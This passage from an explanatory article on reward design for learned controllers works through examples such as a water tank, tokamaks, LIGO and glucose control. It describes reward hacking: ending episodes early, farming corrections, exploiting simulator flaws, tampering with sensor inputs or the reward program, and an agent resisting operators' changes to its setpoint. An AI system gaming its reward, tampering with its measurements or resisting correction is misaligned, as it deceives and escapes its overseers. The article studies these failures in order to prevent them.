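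The gated reward ignores tracking and smoothness until the safety threshold is met. After that, extra margin adds no reward, so a peak of 69 °C scores the same as a peak of 61 °C. If overshooting helps the water warm faster, the policy will tend to run close to the threshold, where a small disturbance can return it to the low reward. A safety gate only gives the policy an incentive to stay safe, so a hard limit needs a constraint or an interlock outside the reward.

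SmoothMax can also lower the total when a good score improves. In the last column of the table, the total falls from 0.128 to 0.124 although tracking improved and nothing got worse. Raising a good score shrinks that score's factor, which leaves even more of the weight on the poor one. The total falls if the good score is more than 1/|α| above it, which is 0.2 for α = −5. If the margin were stuck at 0.1, scores of 0.4 for tracking and smoothness would give a total of 0.19, while scores of 0.9 would give 0.13. The formula can therefore create a mild incentive to make the other components worse, whereas Tracey and colleagues describe a strongly negative α as removing the incentive to improve them. This is harmless if the policy can fix the poor score, because three scores of 0.9 give a total of 0.9, but it matters when the plant can't meet one of the requirements or the policy hasn't yet learned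 how to.

A harsh α also contributed to the narrow reward's failure on the "snowflake" task. Tracey and colleagues suggest that a more accurate plasma boundary might have helped those policies place the second X-point, but the X-point score dominated the total, so improving the boundary barely changed it.

Every combination rule applies to a single time step, and the return then sums the steps, so good steps can compensate for bad ones even under the product or SmoothMax. One TCV task required the policy to stretch the plasma, move it, form an active X-point and then restore the original shape. In training, the total reward rose to about 80 out of 100 and stayed there, for days in the standard set-up. During this time the policy could hold and move the plasma but produced a round boundary with an inactive X-point. Judged by the total alone, the policy seemed to do everything fairly well,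 but it had failed completely at one stage.

### Combined rewards on three tokamaks

The TCV work began with *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022). Conventional designs use separate controllers for the plasma's vertical position, radial position and current, and engineers have to make sure these don't interfere with each other. Degrave and colleagues replaced them with one network, trained on a single reward that combined objectives such as the plasma's current, outline, elongation and X-point location. They recommended specifying as little as possible, so that the algorithm has more freedom in how it reaches the result.

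They took this advice furthest in their "droplets" experiment, which aimed to hold two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. The reward covered the position of each droplet and the rise of its current, but left the shapes free to change as the current increased. The policy kept both droplets stable for the full 200 milliseconds of the experiment. Leaving out a requirement works well when the designer doesn't mind how that property varies, and for these droplets any stable shape was acceptable.

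Degrave and colleagues knew that their simulator represented some plasma conditions poorly, so they used penalties and ended simulated runs early to keep the policy away from those conditions. This made it harder for a policy to exploit flaws in the simulator. They also ended runs when the plasma or the coils broke an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, and the policies learned to stay within these limits. In the main test on the real machine, the average error over the run was 0.62 kA in plasma current and 0.75 cm in shape. The team had considered errors of 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable aims.

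Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) brought the method to DIII-D, a mid-sized tokamak in San Diego. Their reward has three components: the average distance between the plasma's boundary and its target, the distance of the plasma's centre from its target, and the distance of the X-point from its target. Each uses the saturating form with "good" at 0 cm and "bad" at 8 cm, which works out as

score = 2/(1 + 19^(distance/8))

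An error of 1 cm scores 0.82, 4 cm scores 0.37 and 8 cm scores 0.1. SmoothMax with α = −5 combines the three scores, so the lowest one mostly determines the reward. Training runs ended early if the plasma strayed more than 16 cm from its target, where the score is below 0.01.

The team trained the network in simulation with noisy sensors and a wide range of plasma temperatures. On the real machine, the network took over partway through a discharge and commanded 18 shaping coils four thousand times a second. A separate, faster controller for vertical stability could stay on as a backup. In one test, the operators switched off this backup after the network had taken control, and control quality didn't change.

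The first controllers had trouble with plasmas hotter than most of those in their training. In one discharge, the outer boundary moved significantly closer to the vessel wall because the plasma pressure was higher than in the reference case and the network drove 15% less total coil current. For the second series, the team trained the controllers on measured temperature and density profiles, scaled up or down for each run. These controllers kept the overall shape within 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm. The X-point was typically 0.4 cm off horizontally and about 4 cm off vertically.

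The merging rule makes it unlikely that the last error came from a neglected requirement. With equal weights, errors of 1.5, 1 and 4 cm give component scores of 0.73, 0.82 and 0.37 and a SmoothMax total of 0.46, so a policy that saw such errors in training would have gained most by fixing the X-point. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the error to the simulator. The X-point's vertical position is sensitive to how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, and their training did not control that distribution, so reweighting the reward would probably not have helped.

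The controller can also neglect individual points on the plasma boundary, because the shape component is a plain mean over them. If DIII-D's boundary had 32 points, as TCV's does, and one were 8 cm out while the rest were perfect, the mean error would be 0.25 cm and the component would still score 0.95. On the real machine, the larger shape errors were concentrated at the top of the plasma and near the X-point, and Subbotin and colleagues acknowledge that the mean deviation doesn't describe the error at each point. Tracey and colleagues also used SmoothMax to merge the errors at individual boundary points before combining shape with the other components.

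*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines two of the rules in a reward for the HL-3 tokamak in China. It merges seven tracking errors, for the plasma current and six measures of shape and position, using a version of SmoothMax that emphasises the largest error. It then adds a one-point penalty for each coil whose current crosses zero more than once, because the power supplies allow only a single crossing.

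This second part is a weighted sum, so in principle a policy could incur the penalty if tracking improved enough, even though the equipment's limits apply however good the tracking is. Wu and colleagues enforced another limit outside the reward by clipping any voltage command that changed by more than 20 volts in a millisecond, so a policy can't exceed that limit to earn a higher reward.

In Wu and colleagues' longest test, the learned controller ran for 400 milliseconds, including short transitions from and back to the conventional controller. They report that it controlled the plasma's size and shape precisely, but the radial and vertical positions settled with lasting offsets. They attribute the offsets partly to disturbances such as gas injection and heating, and partly to the same coils controlling several shape measures at once. Position control was about as precise as with the existing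 PID system, which did not control the shape.

### A reward defined by frequency at LIGO

LIGO detects gravitational waves by using lasers to measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors 4 km apart. The mirrors hang from pendulums that block most ground vibration above 10 Hz. Below about 3 Hz, electromagnetic actuators have to hold the mirrors' angles steady against ground motion. This control must stay on because the laser light also pushes on the mirrors hard enough to make some of their motions unstable.

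Rewarding small angle errors, as with the tank's temperature, would be inadequate here because of sensor noise. Between 10 and 30 Hz, the band where astronomers want to detect more, the noise in the angle sensors is orders of magnitude larger than the mirrors' real motion. A controller that reacts to those readings shakes the mirrors in response to noise, and the shaking shows up in the gravitational-wave signal but not in the angle measurements. Tracey and Buchli (2025), in *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth*, explain that too little control lets the mirrors swing, while too much amplifies vibrations and drowns out the signal.

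The tank's chattering heater is a mild version of this problem. If the heater alternates between 30 and 50 every minute, the water temperature stays within about half a degree of 60 °C. If it makes the same swing over many hours, the temperature moves by nearly 10 degrees. A reward based on temperature therefore penalises the slow swing heavily and barely penalises the fast one. To discourage the fast swing, the designer has to score the fast part of the command separately.

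Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, did this with filters. A band-pass filter lets through only the oscillations in a chosen range of frequencies, so its output is large when the recent signal contained a lot of motion in that range. This turns frequency, which is a property of a stretch of time, into a number available at every step. The controller that performed best had four filters:

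| Signal | Frequencies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Angle error | below about 3 Hz | keep the mirrors aligned |
| Command | 8–20 Hz | keep noise out of the observation band |
| Command | 20–30 Hz | the same, with stricter thresholds |
| Command | above 30 Hz | prevent excess activity at high frequencies |

An S-shaped function converts each output to a score, which is 0.95 at a "good" level and 0.05 at a "bad" one. The reward is the product of the scores, which Buchli and colleagues describe as a soft logical AND. How the scores are combined matters because the requirements conflict. A controller that sent no commands would score almost perfectly on the last three filters. If the reward were the mean of the scores, this controller would get about 0.7 out of 1 at each step until the growing error ended the run. With the product, it would get almost nothing once the mirrors began to swing.

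The scores in the observation band are a proxy. The team wanted to limit the noise that the controller adds to the gravitational-wave signal, but the sensors can't detect the mirror motion that causes it. They scored the command instead, reasoning that the mechanics of the suspension make the noise in this band depend directly on the size of the command.

Buchli and colleagues added the fourth filter because, with only the angle and observation-band scores, some policies did extremely well on both but moved some of the noise to frequencies above the observation band, where no score applied. Control theory gives a reason to expect something like this, because feedback can't suppress noise at every frequency at once. The new filter's penalty on these higher frequencies is deliberately loose, with a "good" level of 0.5, compared with 0.01 for the 20–30 Hz band.

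They trained in simulation, varying the strength of the ground motion and the frequency of the laser-driven instability from run to run. Before using a policy on the observatory, they tested it against further disturbances, directly measured the size of its commands between 10 and 30 Hz, and inspected the frequency spectra by eye. They also tried the method on a smaller prototype at Caltech, where a failure would have lost less observing time.

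On 5 December 2024 the policy controlled one angular motion of the mirrors at LIGO's Louisiana site for more than ten minutes. This was the hardest such loop to stabilise. The commands between 10 and 30 Hz fell from 0.79 to 0.025 units, a reduction of more than 30 times, and in parts of the band the reduction reached 100 times. The angle error went the other way and roughly tripled, from 11.3 to 33 units. (The units are arbitrary "counts" in LIGO's control system.)

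The thresholds for the angle error, 20 counts for "good" and 300 for "bad", help explain this trade-off. A steady error of 33 counts would score 0.94 and one of 11.3 would score 0.96, so matching the old controller's accuracy would barely have raised the score. The larger error is a deliberate compromise, because the observatory's specification only sets a maximum for the angle error.

An earlier policy, run for 55 minutes in August 2024, reduced the commands in the observation band only about fourfold, with almost the same angle error as the December policy. Its reward scored the entire angle signal, including the fast part, which is mostly sensor noise, whereas the December reward scored only the slow part. The two policies also had different network designs, so the improvement can't be credited to the reward alone.

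Above about 5 Hz, the new controller's output was less steady over time than the old controller's, a side effect that no score covered. In searches for gravitational waves, irregular background noise causes more false alarms than constant noise. Buchli and colleagues judge the effect weak and the overall benefit clear, but they warn that it could matter if the detector becomes more sensitive. They list reducing it as a goal for future policies.

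For comparison, the team designed conventional linear controllers by numerical optimisation. These performed similarly in simulation, but the team considered them unfit for the observatory because they were unstable on their own and reacted too aggressively to disturbances. Tracey and Buchli, who helped develop the new method, estimate that applying it to all of LIGO's mirror controls could help detect hundreds more events a year, but the experiments covered only one control loop.

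### Cooling, distillation and gas treatment

Industrial operators usually want to use as little energy or material as possible. This makes the rule for combining requirements harder to get right than in a tokamak, because each unit of energy saved can offset a little more discomfort or wear. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) handles this by treating many of the building's requirements as constraints on the agent's choices and using the reward mainly for energy. The developers, who included DeepMind and Google staff, reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites, based on their own measurements.

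The Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR announced in 2022 that a learned controller had run a distillation column for 35 consecutive days. It had to keep product quality and liquid levels within range while using as much waste heat as possible. The companies later reported a 40% reduction in steam use compared with manual control. Yokogawa reportedly plans to include the technology in CENTUM, its control system for industrial plants, in November 2026.

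At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several of Yokogawa's learned controllers work together to remove acid gases from natural gas. The companies report that the plant uses 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. These savings could come from a more efficient way of running the plant or from using up a safety margin that the operators had kept on purpose. Telling which would require the reward, the limits and the plant's records from before and after the controllers were introduced.

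### What the published cases reveal about reward hacking

The clearest example of something like reward hacking among these cases is the extra high-frequency energy at LIGO. We know about it because the team looked at the whole spectrum, beyond the bands their reward scored, and described the problem in a supplement to the paper. A company announcing a successful installation has little reason to describe the rewards it tried first.

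The lack of reported hacks in industry is therefore weak evidence that hacks are rare. Nobody outside the companies knows how many policies engineers trained and rejected, or why. Engineers also screen policies before using them on a real plant. The LIGO team chose candidates by their simulated reward and then ran separate tests on them, which would tend to remove the obvious failures before they reached hardware.

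Wu and colleagues are unusually open about their failures. Across two series of experiments on HL-3, the learned controller ran in only six of 13 discharges. In the first series, the plasma often collapsed after control had returned to the conventional system. These were failures of plant operation and provide little evidence about whether a policy gamed its reward.

The successful runs show only that a policy trained on a combined reward met several measured requirements at once on real equipment, for 400 milliseconds on HL-3, up to three seconds on DIII-D and about an hour at LIGO. Runs of this length would not reveal slow damage, such as wear on a valve.

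### Rewards written by language models

Choosing the components, thresholds and weights takes a lot of trial and error, and researchers have tried using language models to do it. An influential early system, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of its simulator, and GPT-4 wrote several candidate rewards as programs. Eureka trained a policy on each candidate, kept the most successful one, and gave GPT-4 a summary of how each component had changed during training to help it write better versions. On 29 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics, its rewards outperformed those written by human experts in 83% of them.

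The system judged success with a separate measure that people had written for each task, such as how far a robot ran. This check is useful because a candidate reward can't be selected simply for being easy to score on. But the search then favours whatever raises the separate measure, even if the measure is flawed. If the measure for the tank were the number of minutes spent between 59 and 61 °C, the search could select a reward that makes the heater chatter violently, since the water would stay in that range. An engineer would have to inspect the heater commands to detect the chattering.

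## How can a controller score well and still run the plant badly?

A controller can score well by keeping water at 60 °C, yet run the plant badly by switching the heater rapidly on and off. This is one of several such failures. A setpoint reward stops a policy from collecting points by making errors and then correcting them, but it can make shutting the plant down score higher than running it. It also doesn't penalize poor control of quantities it leaves out.

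### Ending the run early

Designers often end a simulated run when the plant crosses a safe limit, much as an emergency cut-out would stop the real plant. Suppose the tank's reward is the negative of the squared error, with γ = 0.99, and when the water passes 80 °C the run ends with a penalty of 1,000 points. A half-trained policy that holds the water at 55 °C, 5 degrees too cold, loses 25 points each minute. Over a long run, its discounted loss approaches 25/(1 − 0.99), or 2,500 points.

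The policy can avoid part of that loss by overheating the tank. From 55 °C, full power takes the water past 80 °C in the fifth minute. The policy loses about 950 points to tracking errors on the way and about 960 to the discounted penalty for breaking the safe limit. The total, about 1,900 points, is less than it would lose by staying at 55 °C. Holding exactly 60 °C would score better still, but the algorithm may not have learned to do this, and some plants can't reach their setpoint at all.

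A setpoint reward can lead a controller to end the run early, because the reward is negative and ending the run stops the losses. An open-ended reward such as the water temperature, T, is positive, so ending the run early would not improve the score.

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, dealt with this problem in a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, who can't produce the insulin that controls blood glucose. The policy chose an insulin dose every five minutes. Its reward was the negative of a risk score that rises as glucose leaves the healthy range. The score rises faster on the low side, because too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause coma or death. Fox and colleagues point out that a policy maximises such a reward by ending the run as quickly as possible, which it does by driving glucose to unsafe levels.

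They therefore subtracted 100,000 points when glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL (the healthy range is 70 to 180). That is forty times what a controller would lose by keeping a patient at 70 or 280 mg/dL indefinitely. The paper's risk penalty at either level is 25 points a step, which adds up to 2,500 points with the discount factor of 0.99, the same as for the cold tank. On six simulated patients, the 100,000-point penalty cut the share of test runs that ended in catastrophic failure, with glucose below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% to 0.2%. This fits the idea that some policies had been ending runs early to avoid further losses, but a penalty that large would also discourage dangerous doses that a policy gave for other reasons.

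A fixed penalty for ending an episode early has to exceed the most points a policy could lose by continuing. If the tank were stuck 10 degrees from its setpoint, that loss would be 10,000 points. A penalty that grows with the time remaining, like the one Schäfer and colleagues used on their helicopter, avoids having to guess this number. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty in a diabetes simulator, so that ending early is always worse than continuing.

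Another remedy is to raise the rewards above zero. When Fox and colleagues adapted trained policies to new patients, they dropped the penalty and added 100 points to every reward. Adding a constant doesn't change how policies rank if all runs last equally long, but if a policy can end its run early, the constant makes every further step add to the total score. At 55 °C, the tank's controller would gain 75 points a minute instead of losing 25.

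In *CrazyMARL*, Lorentz, Wahba and colleagues (2025) trained small drones to carry a load on cables. They kept the reward components between 0 and 1 where possible, partly to avoid policies that learn to end the run early. With their discount factor of 0.997, a drone team earning 0.5 points a step can expect about 167 points of discounted future reward. The collision penalty is 2 points, so if a collision ends the run, the loss of future reward is a much bigger deterrent than the penalty.

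Positive rewards cause the opposite problem in tasks that are supposed to end. Suppose the tank heats water in batches. The policy earns exp(−E/2) each minute, where E is the size of the error, and the run ends when the water reaches 60 °C and flows on to the next stage. Reaching 60 °C earns 1 point. Holding the water at 59 °C earns 0.61 points a minute, a discounted total of about 61 at γ = 0.99, so the best policy never delivers the batch. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports a similar case, in which a boat in a racing game circled a lagoon instead of racing. On average it scored 20% higher than human players, although it kept catching fire and did not need to finish the course.

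Rewards between 0 and 1 suit a plant that should run indefinitely well, because the controller has no completion to delay. For the batch tank, the designer could add a completion bonus of more than 100 points, since the controller can get at most 100 by waiting.

### Farming corrections

Designers sometimes reward improvement instead of accuracy, for example by giving one point for every degree by which the error shrinks. A policy that starts far from the setpoint then gets some reward for moving toward it. But if no points are deducted when the error grows, a policy controlling a water tank with a setpoint of 60 °C can keep earning points by cooling and reheating the water. It lets the water cool to 50 °C, which takes three minutes with the heater off or nearly off, and then heats it back up in two. Each recovery earns 10 points, so the policy can collect 120 points an hour indefinitely.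 A policy that warms the tank from 20 to 60 °C and holds it there earns 40 points in total.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to the passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Circling earned reward without reaching the goal, because part of each circle led towards the goal and the agent lost no reward on the rest.

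The remedy is to charge for growing errors at the same rate. Write E₀ for the error at the start and E₁, E₂ and so on for the errors after each minute. Without discounting, the rewards over n minutes add up to

(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (Eₙ₋₁ − Eₙ) = E₀ − Eₙ

This is a telescoping sum, so every error between the first and last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels. An excursion that ends where it began therefore adds nothing to the total reward.

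Discounting upsets the cancellation, because the second appearance of each error comes a minute later and counts for less. Multiplying the new error by γ restores it. The general version assigns a number to every state of the plant, called its *potential* and written Φ. For the tank, Φ could be −E. The extra reward, known as a *shaping reward*, is then

F = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

and its discounted sum over n steps is

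(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀

As the run gets longer, γⁿΦₙ approaches zero, leaving −Φ₀, which depends only on the plant's starting state. With γ = 0.99, the controller loses 9.7 points as the water cools from 60 to 50 °C and regains exactly 9.7 as it warms back to 60 °C.

Single steps can still earn points when nothing improves. Water stuck at 50 °C collects 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 points a minute. Over an endless run, this adds up to a discounted total of 10 points, the same as the policy would get for warming the water to 60 °C. Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. Some steps of a cycle may well earn points, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

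Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a shaping reward of this form to any task's reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that shaping shifts the return of every run by −Φ₀, so for a given starting state all policies, including suboptimal ones, keep their ranking.

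*Robusta* (2021) also restates the theorem's converse. If a shaping reward does not have this form, then for some plant and some original reward, every policy that is optimal with shaping is suboptimal without it. Such a shaping reward may still be harmless on a particular plant, but the designer would have to show that. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to shaping that did not have this form.

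The guarantee depends on some conditions, most of which Bahrpeyma and Klassen spell out:

- The potential depends only on the state. If operators change the setpoint during a run, the setpoint has to count as part of the state.
- In a run without an end, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed bounds.
- In a run that can end, the potential is zero at the end, or at least the policy's actions can't influence it there.
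- If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state.

The condition on endings matters for plants with a cut-out. Suppose a designer uses the water temperature as the potential, reasoning that a warmer tank is closer to its goal, and a run ends when the water passes 80 °C. A policy that overheats the tank from 55 °C in five minutes receives γ⁵ × 81.6, or about 78 points, that a policy running indefinitely never receives. The shaping reward therefore creates another incentive to end the run early. Setting the potential to zero at the end removes this incentive.

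Potential-based shaping helps where the main reward is flat. Under Tracey and colleagues' saturating reward, for example, a minute of full power from a cold start barely changes the tank's score. A shaping reward with Φ = −E gives 40 − 0.99 × 30, or 10.3 points, for the same minute and does not change the optimal policy. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the best return obtainable from each state. This would make learning easy, so designers can try to approximate it.

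The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, and training with neural networks does not match the theory exactly. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 result by Müller and Kudenko, who found that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved training. In theory the constant should make no difference, because it shifts every return equally.

A plain tracking reward such as −|T − 60| gives a controller no reason to leave the setpoint just to earn reward for returning, because every minute away lowers its score. Adding bonuses for progress toward the setpoint can create that incentive. Potential-based shaping prevents this by leaving the original reward's optimal policies unchanged, but those may include policies that damage something the reward doesn't measure.

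### Harm to quantities outside the reward

Sometimes the reward neither encourages such damage nor penalizes it. For example, the tank could have a cooling coil, with a command from 0 to 100 that lowers the settling temperature by one degree per unit. A heater command of 40 with the coil off holds the water at 60 °C, and so does a heater command of 100 with the coil at 60. The second policy uses 160 units of heating and cooling instead of 40, but a tracking reward scores the two equally. The network's initial weights may largely determine which one the algorithm learns.

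In other cases, the controller scores better by causing damage. Suppose a boiler with 100 units of heat supplies two tanks, and the policy controls the first while the second gets whatever is left. The first tank starts at 20 °C, and the second is at 60 °C and needs 40 units to stay there. The policy with the best return for the first tank, about −63 at γ = 0.9, takes all the heat for four minutes and most of it in the fifth, and the second tank falls to 44.6 °C. Another policy could take at most 60 units until the first tank is warm, which takes a little over ten minutes and keeps the second tank at 60 °C. Its return is only about −119, so training on the first tank's error will favour the policy that cools the second tank. A controller that heats one room can deprive a neighbouring room of heat in the same way if both draw on the same supply.

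A setpoint reward doesn't prevent this kind of harm, and a stricter one can make it worse. The more reward a controller gets for keeping errors small and correcting them quickly, the more energy use, wear or discomfort elsewhere it can cause and still increase its total reward. One documented example comes from LIGO, where policies in training did extremely well on both of their scores by moving noise to frequencies that neither score covered.

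The direct remedy is to score more things. Besides the load's position, Lorentz and colleagues' reward for the drones covers the load's swing, the drones' tilt, the cables' tension and jerky commands. Two further terms discourage uneven thrust among a drone's motors and commands near the motors' limits, where the drone has no power in reserve. Such terms address only the problems that the designers thought of. To find others, engineers have to check quantities not included in the reward, as the LIGO team did with the frequency spectrum. For the tank, that would mean recording the energy use, the number of heater switches and the temperature of anything that shares the boiler, and comparing them with the previous controller's records.

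### Good averages that hide excursions

A policy can still score well even if a quantity that the reward measures goes badly wrong for a short time, because a return is a sum and evaluations usually report averages. Suppose that once a day a policy runs the heater at full power for five minutes, then switches it off until the water is back near 60 °C. The temperature peaks at 84.6 °C and exceeds the safe limit in two of the minute-by-minute readings. The error from this overshoot totals about 119 degree-minutes, which averages 0.08 °C over the day's 1,440 minutes. A policy that is always off by a harmless 0.1 °C has a worse average.

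Squared error helps, because it penalizes the overheating as heavily as a constant error of about 1.2 °C. But a policy that held the water at 58.5 °C without ever overheating it would still score worse than the one that overheats the tank every day.

Fox and colleagues had this problem when they chose among the networks saved during training. They tested each network on ten simulated days. When they used the last network saved, almost half of the later test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they used the network with the lowest average risk over the ten days, nearly a fifth still did. They then excluded every network that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL at any point in the ten days, and chose the one with the lowest average risk from the rest. This reduced the failure rate to 0.07%. A network can have a low average risk even if it lets glucose fall dangerously low at one moment,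 and the added rule excludes such networks.

Different summaries can also rank the same controllers differently. The table shows three of the controllers that Fox and colleagues compared on 30 simulated patients. The first two columns are medians.

| Controller | Time in healthy range | Time too low | Runs ending in catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 71.7% | 1.98% | 0.12% |
| Learned policy | 72.7% | 0.73% | 0.07% |
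| PID, told about meals | 76.5% | 3.23% | 0.00% |

The learned policy keeps blood glucose in range for barely more time than PID does, but it spends less than half as much time in the dangerous low region. The PID controller that receives meal announcements spends the most time in range and also the most time too low, though none of its runs failed catastrophically. Fox and colleagues also tried time in range and distance from a target as rewards, but they kept the risk score because it led to less low blood glucose.

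Finding rare excursions takes a lot of testing. One of the learned methods failed catastrophically in 20 of 9,000 ten-day test runs, or about once in 12 years of simulated operation. It didn't fail in a smaller test that covered about 12 years, but at one failure per 12 years, a test of that length would miss the problem more than a third of the time. Shortening the runs from ten days to three lowered the share that failed from 0.22% to 0.05%, so short runs can also make a controller look safer than it is.

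### Exploiting errors in the simulator

All of these measurements assume that the simulator behaves like the plant. Suppose the real tank's heater has a breaker that trips after three consecutive minutes at full power, and the simulator omits it. In simulation, the best policy from a cold start uses full power for four minutes and has a return of about −63 at γ = 0.9. On the real tank, the breaker trips, the heater stays off and the water cools again. If nobody resets the breaker, the return is about −257. A policy that never exceeds 90 units would also work on the real tank, but training favors the first policy because the safer one returns −73 in simulation, ten points lower.

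An optimiser tends to find simulator errors that make a strategy look better than it is, because it searches for the highest simulated score. Errors that make a strategy look worse go unnoticed, because they steer the search away from that strategy. A setpoint reward doesn't prevent this, since the policy does hold the simulated water at 60 °C.

Dharna and colleagues report that cases of models breaking the intended constraints of their training environment are mostly shared as anecdotes. Of the 26 cases they collected, 16 had not been documented before, so here too published failures are probably a poor guide to how often this happens.

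One defence is to keep the policy out of conditions that the simulator represents badly. Degrave and colleagues did this for their tokamak by using penalties and ending simulated runs early. Another defence is to vary the simulator from run to run, so that a strategy relying on one exact value often fails during training. Lorentz and colleagues varied the maximum thrust of each drone's motors between about 0.1 and 0.16 newtons and the motors' response time between 4 and 50 milliseconds. They also added sensor noise and random pushes. The trained policy flew real drones without further training. Its typical error in holding position was 6.4 cm in still air and 7.7 cm in a wind averaging 3.5 metres per second.

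Lorentz and colleagues always trained the policy with a 0.3 m cable. In later simulated tests, moderately longer cables raised the success rate, while cables over a metre long lowered it. Shorter cables lowered it sharply, which they link to a greater risk of collision. Because success didn't peak at exactly 0.3 m, the policy was probably not exploiting that particular value. In this kind of test, a score that collapses after a small change to the simulator is a warning sign of an exploit.

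Random variation covers only the properties that someone decides to vary. Changing the tank's heat loss or its thermometer's delay from run to run would not reveal the missing breaker. A cautious trial on the real tank would reveal it if the trial included a start from cold.

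## Can a controller satisfy the sensor instead of the plant?

A cautious trial reveals a missing breaker because the thermometer shows the water cooling, but the same trial can look perfect if the thermometer is wrong. A setpoint reward computed from a sensor leads the controller to hold the sensor's reading at the setpoint, so the water ends up at whatever temperature produces that reading.

### A thermometer too close to the heater

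Suppose the tank's thermometer sits near the heating element, so that its reading is 0.8 of the water temperature plus 0.2 of the element temperature. The element runs 3u degrees hotter than the water, where u is the heater command. Then

reading = 0.8T + 0.2(T + 3u) = T + 0.6u

Once the tank has settled, a command of u holds the water at 20 + u °C, so the sensor reading is 20 + 1.6u °C. A command of 25 therefore gives a reading of 60 °C when the water is at only 45 °C.

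A PID controller makes the same error, because its integral term also drives the reading to 60 °C, and better tuning only makes the water reach the wrong temperature sooner.

A learned policy with the reward −|reading − 60| settles at the same place. From a cold start, it can set the heater to 57 in the first minute. The hot element brings the reading to 60 °C at once, while the water is still at 26 °C. The policy then turns the heater down as the water warms, which keeps the reading at 60 °C. Its return is exactly 0, whereas the best return with an accurate thermometer was about −63.

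An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the thermometer touched a cold outer wall and read 0.6 of the water temperature plus 0.4 of the room temperature, the water would be at 87 °C when the thermometer read 60 °C, which is past the safe limit. A cut-out that used the same thermometer would not trip.

So far this is an ordinary control fault, and moving the thermometer fixes it.

### What a learner adds

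Suppose the tank also has a stirrer. With the stirrer off, heat leaves the element more slowly, so the element runs, say, 6u degrees above the water instead of 3u. The reading becomes T + 1.2u, and less heat is needed to produce the same reading.

| Tank, once settled | Heater command | Water | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate thermometer | 40 | 60 °C | 60 °C |
| Thermometer near the element, stirrer on | 25 | 45 °C | 60 °C |
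| Thermometer near the element, stirrer off | 18 | 38 °C | 60 °C |

The PID controller controls only the heater. A learning algorithm that also controls the stirrer can discover that stopping it warms the thermometer. Whether it does depends on its access, exploration and incentive.

The policy needs access to something that affects the reading, here the stirrer, and the reward has to depend on that reading.

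The algorithm also has to try the right combination of commands. Suppose the reward subtracts 0.1 points per unit of heat. If the policy stops the stirrer and leaves the heater at 25, the reading jumps to 75 °C and the policy loses 15 points in that minute, which take about twenty minutes of reduced heating to recover. If it also cuts the heater to about 13 in the same minute, the reading stays at 60 °C and the saving starts immediately. An algorithm that varies both commands at random is likely to find this combination eventually, but one that changes a single command at a time might go back to stirring after the first minute's loss.

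The energy term creates the incentive here, because stopping the stirrer cuts the heating penalty from 2.5 to 1.8 points a minute. With a pure tracking reward, both policies score 0, so stopping the stirrer gains nothing. Tracking can also create the incentive if the plant can't reach its setpoint. If the heater were worn and could deliver only 20 units, the reading would stick at 52 °C with the stirrer on but could reach 60 °C with it off. Stopping the stirrer would then gain 8 points a minute from tracking alone.

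### Changing the reward function or its inputs

Stopping the stirrer is reward tampering because it changes how the reading relates to the water. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function's *input*, which they define as changing how the observations relate to the features that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer intended. Some change in this relation is normal, since a robot's camera view changes when the robot turns its head.

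Tampering with the *reward function* changes the program that computes the score, or the feedback used to train that program. If the tank's policy could overwrite the setpoint stored in the reward program, it could change 60 to 20 and score 0 while the tank stayed cold. Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of tampering in a grid game where an agent should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. In one version, the agent can flip a switch that makes rocks count as a gain. In the other, it can add fake diamonds to what it sees.

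The distinction matters because the remedies differ. To stop an agent from changing its reward function, Everitt and colleagues propose that it evaluate all its plans with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by overwriting the setpoint, because the current function still scores a cold tank at −40 a minute. It may still try to stop operators from changing the setpoint, depending on how it predicts its own later behavior. An agent that ignores how such changes would affect its later actions has no incentive to resist them.

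This remedy doesn't help with the stirrer, because the current reward function also gives the maximum reward for a reading of 60 °C. For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the whole history of observations and actions, or on the agent's estimate of the plant's state. The tank's reward could subtract 0.6u from the reading when the stirrer is on and 1.2u when it is off. Someone has to know those corrections, or the agent has to learn them from observations that sometimes reveal the true temperature.

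### Cameras as sensors

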